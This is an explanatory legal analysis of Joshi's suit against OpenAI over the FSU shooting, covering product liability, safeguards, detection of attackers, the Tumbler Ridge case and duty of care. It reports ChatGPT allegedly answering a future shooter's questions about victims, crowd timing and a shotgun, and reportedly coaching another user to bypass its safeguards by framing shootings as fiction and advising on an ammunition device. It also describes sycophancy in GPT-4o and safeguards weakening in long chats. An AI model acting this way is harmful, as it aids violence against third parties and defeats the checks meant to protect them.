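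Joshi's lawyers say a reasonable consumer would expect ChatGPT not to give encouragement and guidance for a school shooting, or to let someone keep using it when his criminal intent was apparent. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but the published messages are a less clear case. Most people would expect an answer if they asked when a student union was busiest, but they might not if they had asked earlier the same morning about "3 plus" victims at that university. So a lot depends on whether a jury considers Ikner's questions one at a time or together. It is also unclear what ordinary users expect about human review. Many probably assume that nobody at OpenAI reads their conversations, and would not like to learn otherwise.

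Ikner's alleged purpose is another problem for the design-defect claim, because courts have generally refused to call a gun defective when it worked as its makers intended and a criminal shot someone with it. Joshi's lawyers come close to conceding the comparison when they write that Ikner used ChatGPT "in the manner in which it was intended, but in a malicious manner". They respond that OpenAI knew people might misuse ChatGPT in this way. They could also argue that ChatGPT, unlike a gun, may be able to detect what its user wants to do because it processes language.

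Joshi can rely on *West* to answer the objection that her husband, Chabba, was a bystander who never used ChatGPT. In that case, a reversing road grader hit a woman, and the Florida Supreme Court held that strict liability protects foreseeable bystanders as well as users. An ordinary driver expects a car's brakes to protect pedestrians, and a jury could think about chatbots in the same way. But nobody hit the woman in *West* on purpose, so the case does not resolve the objection that a third person deliberately killed Chabba.

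The risk-benefit test should compare ChatGPT as it was in April 2025 with a version that had better safeguards. If the test instead weighed the shooting against everything useful that ChatGPT does, almost no plaintiff could win. Florida law also requires the jury to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the company made the product, not at the time of the injury or trial. Because OpenAI updates ChatGPT often, that presumably means when it released the version Ikner was using.

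### Would the proposed safer designs have worked?

Paragraph 147 of the *Complaint* lists fourteen measures that OpenAI could have taken, but the list is not very specific. Twelve of the measures link to Google searches instead of technical studies, and the *Complaint* gives no figures for how well any of them works or what it costs. OpenAI already used some of them in some form. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers so that it learns to produce better ones, is a large part of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Joshi will need experts to explain what a better version would have looked like.

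**Filters** check a user's message before the model answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. A filter might well have stopped the alleged conversation about which head wounds are most likely to kill. It would have been much less useful against a question about opening hours or a safety catch, unless OpenAI was willing to block the same questions from students and hunters. The measures against "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting a model to break its rules, seem irrelevant because Ikner used no such tricks in the published messages.

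Good filters existed before the shooting. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published earlier in 2025 by the AI company Anthropic, reported that filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one of the company's models from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The filters added about 24 per cent to computing costs and led the model to refuse slightly more harmless requests. This helps Joshi show that filters were affordable. But Anthropic was mainly trying to block information about weapons of mass destruction, which is easier to recognise than a dangerous pattern in ordinary questions.

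**Intent classification** is meant to address that problem. A second model would assess what the user was trying to do, so that "what about 3 plus at fsu" might change how ChatGPT treated the later question about the union. The main drawback is false alarms. If one user in a million were planning an attack, and a classifier caught nine in ten of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, it would flag more than a thousand harmless people for every attacker it caught. These numbers are made up, but the problem arises whenever a classifier is looking for something very rare. A false alarm does little harm if ChatGPT only asks a question or declines to answer, and much more if it leads to a visit from the police.

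**Less sycophancy** would mean training ChatGPT to agree with users and flatter them less readily. This might have made it more likely to challenge Ikner about his politics or his loneliness. It is less clear what difference it would have made on the last morning, when he was mostly asking for facts. The measure should cost little to run, but users tend to like agreeable answers, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings has to give up some of the agreeableness those ratings reward.

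**Memory that tracks risk** would keep a running record of a user's topics, behaviour and mood. It could have connected Ikner's remarks about suicide with his interest in Timothy McVeigh and his March 2025 questions about school shootings. But OpenAI would also be keeping a psychological file on every user, including the great majority who will never hurt anyone, and many people would consider that a worse product.

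**Human review** is the only measure on the list that could have brought the police to FSU. At 9:27, Ikner asked how many victims it takes to get into the media, and the shooting began about two and a half hours later. In that time, a reviewer would have had to see the messages, understand them, work out who and where Ikner was, and persuade someone to act. This is possible, but it would need staff on duty at all hours and a system good enough to put the right conversation at the top of the queue.

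Several of these measures depend on a model's ability to make sense of information spread over many messages, and evidence from 2025 suggests that models struggle with this. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested leading models on the same tasks, with the information given either all at once or over several messages. On average, the models did 39 per cent worse when the information was spread out. The tasks did not involve violence, so this evidence is indirect. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

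Each side can use OpenAI's statement. Joshi can present it as an admission that the design had a known weakness, though she would have to show that the company knew about it before April. OpenAI can say that nobody in the industry had solved the problem, so a safer design was not yet available. Newer models may handle long conversations much better, but that would not prove much about early 2025 under Florida's rule about the state of knowledge. Federal evidence rules also generally bar a plaintiff from using improvements made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, though Joshi can use them to show that an improvement was feasible if OpenAI disputes that.

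Joshi's lawyers also quote Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, in the complaint as saying that "we don't yet have strong scientific knowledge for fixing these models". Adler was arguing that companies should be more careful, but OpenAI could use the quote to argue that the alternatives in paragraph 147 were not ready.

### Did OpenAI rush the version that Ikner used?

Joshi's lawyers argue over several pages that OpenAI hurried its models to market. They describe pressure from Microsoft, citing a *New York Times* report that the head of Microsoft's AI division shouted at an OpenAI employee on a video call. They also cite reports that OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said testing took less time because the company had become better at it.

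They never say which model Ikner was using, and he couldn't have used, or probably didn't use, several of the models they criticise.

The most damaging episode in the account by Joshi's lawyers is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users too much. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI later admitted that launching it was "the wrong call". But OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting. The lawyers say only that it happened "that month", and their gross-negligence count cites "felt off" as an example of a warning that OpenAI ignored. The dating error could matter because that is the only count under which Joshi seeks punitive damages.

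They also object that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI released that model three days before the shooting, but only to software developers, and did not add it to ChatGPT until May.

The dates for o3 and o4-mini are closer, since OpenAI released them on 16 April, the day before the attack. Both are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that it had had less time with them than with earlier models and could not make "robust capability assessments". (The complaint dates METR's report to "the day before the shooting, April 26, 2025", but the shooting was on 17 April and the report came out on 16 April.) At first only paying subscribers could use o3, and nobody has reported whether Ikner was one. ChatGPT also began answering his question about a shooting at FSU within about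 two seconds, which would be quick for a reasoning model. Even if he did use one, more testing time would not necessarily have shown how it responds to a lonely student asking about guns, because METR was looking for abilities that might lead to a catastrophe, such as acting independently of human control.

Ikner most likely used an earlier release of GPT-4o, at least for most of the period after OpenAI launched that model in May 2024. Joshi's lawyers allege that people inside OpenAI warned in 2024 that GPT-4o was "sycophantic and manipulative", and that the company released it anyway. If this is true, it is much better evidence than the April 2025 update, because it concerns roughly the right model and comes before the shooting. But the lawyers cite no source for it, and they would need documents or witnesses from OpenAI to prove it.

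The rest of the testing history could still help Joshi by suggesting that OpenAI habitually gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts, and a judge might let her look for earlier examples in discovery. Evidence of such a habit would support the negligence counts, which concern the company's behaviour. It would add little to the strict-liability count, because how carefully a company tested a product doesn't determine whether the product is defective. Discovery should also establish which model produced each answer, since OpenAI's records would presumably show this.

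### What warning would have helped?

The failure-to-warn count is probably the weakest of the product claims. Joshi's lawyers say that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could reinforce delusions and help people plan violence, that ordinary people could not see this, and that the company never told the public. This is somewhat inconsistent with their claim elsewhere that it is "widely accepted" that ChatGPT is inherently dangerous without proper testing and safeguards. Parts of the count also seem to belong in a stalking case. They refer to content "targeting" real individuals and to "fixation on identifiable individuals", but nobody has suggested that Ikner was fixated on Chabba.

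Causation is the larger problem. Under Florida law, a plaintiff must show that the missing warning caused the injury, and a claim can fail if the person didn't read the existing warnings or already knew about the danger. Conway allowed Garcia's claim because Garcia said specifically that, if she had known about the risks, she would have stopped her son Sewell from using the app and looked for more help. Sewell was a child, and she was in a position to act.

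It is hard to tell a similar story about Chabba. A notice on ChatGPT's website saying that some users might become violent would have given him no reason to stay away from FSU on a particular Thursday. Ikner was the one using the product, but if he was already planning a massacre, a warning that ChatGPT might encourage harmful ideas would hardly have stopped him. A warning a year earlier, when he was mainly lonely and depressed, might plausibly have made him trust it less, but that is close to guesswork.

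Ikner's family would be the nearest equivalent to Garcia. His stepmother owned the guns, and she might have locked them away if she had known what he was discussing with ChatGPT. But Ikner was an adult, and Joshi's lawyers do not allege that his stepmother knew he used ChatGPT or would have acted on a general warning about it. They say instead that warnings would have helped users, bystanders, the police "and OpenAI itself" to detect the danger sooner. A warning seems unlikely to have helped OpenAI, which, according to Joshi, already knew about the risks.

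Chabba might have lived if OpenAI had sent the police Ikner's name and his questions about FSU on the morning of 17 April. But that would have been a report about one user, not a warning about a product, and OpenAI could have made it only if someone there or some system had detected what he was asking.

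## Could OpenAI have recognised the danger before the shooting?

No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI read Phoenix Ikner's messages before the shooting. Joshi's lawyers say Ikner's conversations as a whole made the danger obvious. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360.

Both claims could be true. Someone who read Ikner's questions from the morning of 17 April in order would probably have been worried. But OpenAI's staff can't read everything that people type into ChatGPT, so they would have seen those questions only if software had flagged them first. Joshi therefore needs to show that a reasonably careful company would have had software that could flag them, and staff who would have reviewed them within about two and a half hours.

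Joshi's case would be much simpler if OpenAI's software did flag Ikner and staff dismissed the alert or never reviewed it. The company's internal records should show whether that happened.

### What was OpenAI looking for in April 2025?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted in late August, appears to be the published description of its review process closest to the date of the shooting. When the company detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. The company did not say when it had set up this process, how many conversations the team reviewed, or whether anyone was on duty at all hours.

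OpenAI also said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Ikner was much more explicit about suicide than about violence, but under the August rule his suicidal remarks alone would not have led to a police referral, even if a reviewer had seen them.

The post also said that OpenAI's classifiers, the programs that sort content by risk, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through answers that the company meant to block. It said OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another. Joshi's lawyers also say ChatGPT missed warning signs spread over several chats, although they focus mainly on violence.

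None of this proves what systems OpenAI had four months earlier. The best indirect evidence comes from June 2025, when the company's systems flagged a user in Canada over violent content. OpenAI is unlikely to have built those systems entirely in the few weeks after the FSU shooting, so it probably had some way of finding violent users in April, though it may not have been able to find a user like Ikner.

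After the shooting, OpenAI found Ikner's account and told the police about it, but looking up a known suspect is much easier than identifying a future attacker. There is no public record of whether OpenAI's search turned up an earlier alert.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Canadian user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, was 18 when she killed her mother and younger brother on 10 February 2026 at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

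OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Systems that scan for misuse, including possible violence, had detected the account, but the company did not refer her to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and OpenAI's staff debated alerting the police before deciding against it, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She later opened a second account and continued using ChatGPT.

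The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made that decision. The government of British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal standard for contacting the police, and it denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column by a Korean lawyer, 정 (Jeong, 2026), sets out both positions and notes that nobody has yet proved how specific the messages were, who decided against a report, or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

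Sam Altman wrote to the community in spring 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. He was apologising for the company's decision, without conceding that the law had required it to report the account.

Later reporting suggests that some of Van Rootselaar's conversations were much more explicit than anything published from Ikner's. The American magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In November it reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better. If these reports are right, ChatGPT gave her practical help, a serious problem for OpenAI beyond its failure to call the police.

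### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and their families filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs joined the litigation in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The new plaintiffs include teachers, students and a principal who were at the school. They accuse OpenAI of making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

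British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province wants OpenAI to pay the public costs of recovering from the shooting, and the court to order changes to how the company handles conversations that suggest violence. The plaintiffs also make a product claim similar to Joshi's, alleging that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in a way that accepted and reinforced a user's violent thinking.

OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge cases belonged in British Columbia. Its lawyers said that the witnesses and records were there, and that the shooting raised questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun laws and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). By the end of October, the company was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to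 *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press. A company can consistently accept a province's courts and dispute what its regulator may demand, but together the two positions probably did little to help OpenAI's reputation there.

OpenAI then asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more since the parties raised the issue. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.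 Corley added that many of the chats were already public through the press.

She allowed the parties to black out references to third parties and practical guidance on making explosives and other weapons. She refused to let them black out possible sexual content, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who had said she was a minor with mental-health problems.

Corley told the plaintiffs to publish their amended complaints and some of their briefs on 8 December. The complete logs are a separate exhibit, and the parties still have to negotiate what to seal, according to Bot Mutiny. Headlines about the "release" of the conversations therefore slightly overstate the order.

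On 7 December, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs were quoting selectively. The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replied that she had complained about the updates and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent.

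These figures suggest that ChatGPT was not simply doing whatever she asked, which helps OpenAI. But 1,800 refusals to one person is a lot, and a plaintiff could ask why so many did not lead OpenAI to look more closely at the second account. It would help to know how many of the refusals concerned violence, how many came before the ban, and how many requests ChatGPT granted, but the published summary of the motion does not include these numbers.

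### What does Tumbler Ridge show about Ikner?

Joshi can use the Canadian case as evidence that detection was feasible. Within weeks of the FSU shooting, OpenAI's software flagged one user among hundreds of millions, and employees read what she had written. A jury might reasonably ask why the same software could not have flagged Ikner.

OpenAI can answer that Van Rootselaar was easier to detect. She described gun violence, while Ikner, in his published messages, mostly asked about news coverage, opening hours and how guns work. Software that reacts to violent descriptions could catch her and miss him. Her case also shows that detection did not necessarily lead to a call to the police, which Joshi says should have happened.

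The timing also differed. OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar's account eight months before her attack, so a reviewer might have taken the danger seriously without thinking it imminent. Ikner asked his most worrying questions only hours before the shooting. A reviewer could well have judged that danger imminent, but would have had very little time to identify him and reach the police. A rule that reserves referrals for imminent threats can therefore fail whether the warning signs appear months or hours before an attack.

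The most useful evidence for Joshi in OpenAI's files would be an alert on Ikner's account from before the morning of the shooting. By then he had already asked about Timothy McVeigh and school shootings and, according to her lawyers, uploaded photographs of guns. If staff had reviewed his account in March 2025, the company could no longer say that it had no reason to notice him among hundreds of millions of users. Nothing published so far suggests that staff reviewed the account then.

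### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI described its monitoring more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published twelve days before Joshi sued. Automated tools look for signs of trouble in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a more detailed investigation, in which other staff assess the risk against set criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

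OpenAI now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others, whereas in its August 2025 post it said only that it "may" do so. It also says its criteria are flexible because someone planning an attack may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Ikner fits that description fairly well, since he never stated a plan in his published messages.

OpenAI also said it had strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs in long conversations, and acknowledged that a message which looks harmless on its own can be worrying as part of a pattern. This is close to what Joshi's lawyers argue, but OpenAI wrote it in April 2026, a year after the shooting, so it does not necessarily show what the company could have done at the time.

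OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm they did, even when the information is available elsewhere online. It will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse.

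That last change might have affected ChatGPT's answers to Ikner about the student union and the shotgun if it had treated his earlier questions as warning signs. OpenAI has not defined "warning signs". It says it is still working out how to recognise them reliably and when to intervene, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company can argue from this that the problem was even harder in early 2025. Joshi can reply that a company unable to recognise warning signs should have been more cautious about answering questions like Ikner's.

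OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the rules that users must follow, took effect on 20 November and replaced a version from October 2025. Both versions came after the shooting, so neither applied to Ikner's account while he was using it.

### Why are attackers so hard to pick out?

Any system for finding attackers has the same problem with false alarms as intent classification, because so few users are about to attack anyone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT has 500 million users, 50 of whom are about to carry out an attack, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 45 attackers and about 500,000 harmless people, so only about one alert in 11,000 would be correct.

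A better detector would help, but perhaps less than one might expect, because of what statisticians call the base-rate problem. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, it would still raise about 5,000 false alarms, or more than a hundred for every attacker.

OpenAI could use this to argue that it had no practical way of knowing about Ikner. But a company doesn't have to act on the first alert. It can flag accounts with a detector that takes little computing power, run a more careful automated check on those, and have people read only what remains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second check and the human reviewers each keep 90 per cent of the attackers and clear 99 per cent of the harmless people who reach them.

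| Stage | Attackers left | Harmless people left |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | about 500 million |
| First detector | 45 | about 500,000 |
| Automated check of the whole account | about 40 | about 5,000 |
| Human review | about 36 | about 50 |

At the end, roughly four in ten of the people still under suspicion would be real attackers. The human work also looks manageable. At ten minutes each, the 5,000 reviews would take about 830 hours, or a day's work for about a hundred people. OpenAI would need a sizeable team if that many cases arrived every day, but only a handful of people if they arrived over a year.

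The table is too optimistic in one respect, because the harmless people the first detector flags are disproportionately crime novelists, gun collectors, students writing about Columbine and people with violent thoughts that they will never act on. A second check would find many of them suspicious for the same reasons. Each stage also takes time, and there was little time on the morning of the shooting.

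Combining different signals would partly solve this problem. If one user in a hundred mentioned suicide, one in a hundred asked about school shootings and one in a hundred uploaded photographs of guns, and these habits were unrelated, only about 500 of the 500 million users would have all three. The habits are surely related to some extent, so the true number would be higher, but still far smaller than the five million users with any given one.

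If the published accounts of his chats are accurate, Ikner had all three, and on the last morning he was also asking about a shooting at his own university. A system that looked at his whole account would have had a reasonable chance of ranking him among the highest-risk users. The base-rate problem is therefore a good reason not to expect OpenAI to report everyone who asks an alarming question, but a weaker reason not to expect it to have noticed Ikner. It is unclear whether OpenAI or anyone else had a system in April 2025 that could combine such signals across hundreds of millions of accounts.

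By 2026 OpenAI was clearly selecting only a small number of cases to refer to law enforcement. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or a little over two a day. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it did not say how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many conversations its systems had examined. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how often the referrals were right, and even with them, they couldn't tell how many attackers the company missed.

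### What would wider reporting cost?

OpenAI could catch more attackers by reporting people on weaker evidence, but it would also send the police to more people who had done nothing wrong. Many users tell ChatGPT things that they would not tell a friend. Ikner discussed his depression with it for a year. If users thought a remark about violence might lead to a police visit, some would stop confiding in ChatGPT, including people whom it might otherwise have persuaded to see a counsellor.

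One of the cases that OpenAI cited as a success shows how serious a referral can be for the person reported. The company passed information about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian authorities. They accused him of discussing plans, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

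Privacy law may also limit what a company can disclose voluntarily. Jeong notes that under Korean law, a company that hands over a user's conversations could face a dispute about whether the danger was urgent enough to justify it, but could face a negligence claim if it stays silent. Jeong also suggests that a company that looks for dangerous users may end up with more responsibility than one that never looks. If courts imposed that extra responsibility, they could discourage companies from monitoring.

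OpenAI has options short of calling the police. In Ikner's case, ChatGPT could have declined to answer, asked what he had in mind or ended the chat. OpenAI would have needed much less evidence to justify any of these steps than to justify a police referral, but none of them would have alerted anyone at FSU.

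## Did OpenAI owe a duty to people its user might harm?

Joshi's negligence claims depend on showing that OpenAI owed a duty of care to her husband, Tiru Chabba, although he was a stranger to the company. A company that could have noticed a danger does not always have a legal duty to act. Under Florida law, Joshi has a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to be careful about how ChatGPT answered Phoenix Ikner, but a much weaker argument that it had to alert the police.

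OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360. The published summary of Joshi's response covers free speech, so her complaint is the best public source for her position on duty. Her lawyers cite no case law in the complaint, which is normal, but a few Florida decisions will probably influence the ruling.

### Did OpenAI fail to act, or did it create the risk?

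In general, the law does not require anyone to control another adult or warn people about him. In *K.M. v. Publix Super Markets* (2005), a supermarket knew that one of its employees was a convicted sex offender. A co-worker who did not know this left her child with him, and he molested the child. A Florida appeals court held that the supermarket had no duty to warn the mother.

A special relationship, such as the one between a jailer and a prisoner or a school and its pupils, can create an exception. Florida courts have also considered whether the defendant controlled the person who did the harm, the place where it happened or the thing that caused it. OpenAI controlled ChatGPT but not Ikner, the campus or the guns, and a judge would have to interpret that last category broadly to find that ChatGPT was the thing that injured Chabba.

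The law is different when the defendant's own conduct creates the danger. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a power company's employee marked out where it was safe to dig, and a man using a trenching machine then hit an underground cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must take reasonable care to protect the people inside it. The court added that "as the risk grows greater, so does the duty".

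OpenAI can rely on the general rule if it merely failed to stop Ikner, and Joshi would then have to find an exception. But if OpenAI created or increased the danger, Joshi can rely on *McCain* without showing a special relationship.

Joshi alleges both acts, such as explaining a shotgun's safety catch, and omissions, such as not telling the police. But an omission can be part of a larger act. A driver who doesn't brake has done more than fail to act, because he set the car moving, whereas a passer-by who watches the car approach usually owes nothing to the person in its path. Joshi argues that OpenAI was like the driver, since it put ChatGPT on the market and ChatGPT kept answering. To defeat that argument, OpenAI has to persuade the judge that it was more like the passer-by.

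### How far does a duty based on created risk extend?

The *Complaint* alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to users and "any other foreseeable persons" not to distribute a product that would encourage users to harm others. Its wording comes close to that of *McCain* only once, in the gross-negligence count, which alleges that ChatGPT "created a substantial zone of danger".

*McCain* helps Joshi because it makes duty fairly easy to establish. The Florida Supreme Court distinguished between duty, which depends on whether the defendant's conduct creates a general threat of harm, and proximate cause, which depends on the particular injury. To establish duty, Joshi can therefore argue that OpenAI could foresee some users asking for help with violence, without having to show that it could have foreseen a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April. In a statement about the suit, she said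 "it was only a matter of time before it happened again", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*.

OpenAI could object that the power company in *McCain* caused an accident, while Ikner is accused of a deliberate crime. *Dorsey v. Reider* (2014) weakens that objection. Reider, who was drunk, followed Dorsey out of a bar and blocked his escape between two vehicles. Reider's friend took a tomahawk from Reider's truck and hit Dorsey on the head with it. The Florida Supreme Court held that Reider owed Dorsey a duty because his own conduct had created a foreseeable zone of risk, even though someone else struck the blow. But Reider was there and had started the confrontation, so he is much easier to blame than a software company.

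*Pollack v. Cruz* (2020) is probably the most difficult Florida precedent for Joshi. After a gunman killed seventeen people at a Parkland high school in 2018, victims' relatives sued a mental-health provider that had treated him as an outpatient. A Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims, holding that an outpatient's criminal attack on other people was outside the zone of risk created by the provider. OpenAI can argue that if a provider that had treated the gunman owed no duty to his victims, a chatbot company owes no duty to people its user harms.

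Joshi's best answer is that the clinic had not helped the gunman prepare. She alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner how to use the guns and when the student union was busiest. The clinic's treatment involved no affirmative acts of that kind. OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers available elsewhere. That partly responds to Joshi's point, because repeating what anyone can look up may add very little risk, but it is mainly an argument about causation. A person who gives someone a widely available map can still have a duty to be careful if he knows the recipient is planning an ambush.

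How the judge defines the risk could matter a great deal. Joshi's lawyer Bakari Sellers has said the case concerns "the duty owed to the American public", according to News From The States. That may be too broad for a court, since judges worry about duties with no clear limit. Such a duty might also apply to search engines, libraries and map publishers, which all give information to some people who will misuse it.

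A narrower argument would start with Ikner's messages on the morning of the shooting. Once he had asked about "3 plus at fsu", the people at risk were those on one campus, and ChatGPT's later answers about guns and crowds arguably increased the danger to them. This argument would limit the duty sensibly, but it would also make Joshi's case depend more on what OpenAI knew or should have noticed. The broader argument avoids that problem because it concerns how OpenAI designed ChatGPT for everyone.

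Courts in other states have disagreed about similar claims against technology companies. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver allegedly sped to record her speed with a Snapchat feature, and hit another car. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's duty to design its product with reasonable care can extend to people hurt by a user's deliberate but foreseeable misuse. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeals court found that Apple owed no duty to a family hit by a driver who was using FaceTime, its video-calling app. Neither decision binds a court applying Florida law. *Maynard* is more useful to Joshi, although the driver in that case was reckless and was not trying to kill anyone.

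### Would that duty include calling the police?

Even if OpenAI had a duty to be careful about ChatGPT's answers, that duty would not necessarily have required it to report Ikner, because a milder step might have been enough.

Joshi could try to base a duty to warn on section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the summary of American law that Florida used for strict liability. Under that section, a person who later realises, or should realise, that their act has created an unreasonable risk of harm must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. If ChatGPT had already helped Ikner prepare, refusing his next question might not have been enough, and a warning might have been the only reasonable precaution left. The argument is plausible, but it works only if OpenAI realised or should have realised the danger in time.

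Joshi's lawyers emphasize design more than reporting. They fault OpenAI for not building a product that would "appropriately alert a human" that the police might need to investigate. Elizabeth Mall, who is also suing over the FSU shooting, alleges more directly in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that OpenAI failed to report the conversations. Joshi's approach is probably safer because it treats the missing alert as part of a dangerous product instead of relying on a separate duty to call the police.

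OpenAI can also point out that legislatures can pass a law requiring reports when they want them. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, though it does not require them to search for it. In April 2025, federal law had no equivalent requirement for planned shootings. A judge might conclude that lawmakers should decide who must report, what evidence is enough and how to protect innocent users. Joshi can reply that courts developed negligence law without a statute for every new danger.

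### Did OpenAI promise to protect the public?

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help, a principle that Florida courts call the undertaker's doctrine. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), a truck killed a boy who was walking to his school bus stop in the dark. A power company had a contract to maintain the streetlights, and one of them was out. The Florida Supreme Court held that because the company had taken on the job, it owed a duty of care to people who used the street.

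Joshi's lawyers say that OpenAI Foundation, the group's nonprofit parent, voluntarily took on a similar duty through its charter and its mission to benefit "all of humanity". They argue that this duty also covers the Foundation's subsidiaries.

This is the weakest of their arguments about duty. Maintaining a particular set of streetlights is a specific service, so a court can say what careful maintenance would involve. A company can infer almost nothing from a promise to benefit humanity about what it should have done for Chabba. The mission also concerns artificial general intelligence, which Joshi's lawyers describe as "a more advanced form of AI than ChatGPT was designed to be". Companies would have a good reason to stop making broad mission statements if those statements created duties to everyone mentioned in them.

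The problem is worse when the lawyers apply the idea to warnings. They say that OpenAI voluntarily undertook to warn the public about ChatGPT's dangers, but in the next paragraph they say that it has never given any such warning. A company can be liable for doing a job badly once it has started, but it is hard to see how OpenAI ever started warning the public.

OpenAI's monitoring of dangerous users would make a better basis for the argument. If the company was already checking conversations for threats in April 2025, it was doing something meant at least partly to protect other people. Joshi would still have to show that OpenAI's careless monitoring increased the danger, that OpenAI had taken over someone else's duty, or that the harm happened because someone relied on the monitoring. There is no sign that FSU or the campus police took fewer precautions because they expected OpenAI to spot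 attackers. A system that missed Ikner probably did not make Chabba less safe than no monitoring would have.

In April 2026, OpenAI said "we notify law enforcement" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). A future victim might argue that OpenAI thereby undertook to report dangerous users, but the statement cannot help Joshi much because it came a year after the shooting. Florida's Supreme Court also held, in a 2004 case against the state's highway patrol, that an organisation's written procedures do not by themselves create a duty of care, although they can be evidence of what reasonable care requires.

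### Was continuing to serve Ikner like selling a gun to a drunk man?

Joshi's negligent-entrustment claim is that OpenAI should have stopped supplying ChatGPT to Ikner. Her lawyers say the company could have suspended or restricted his account at any time.

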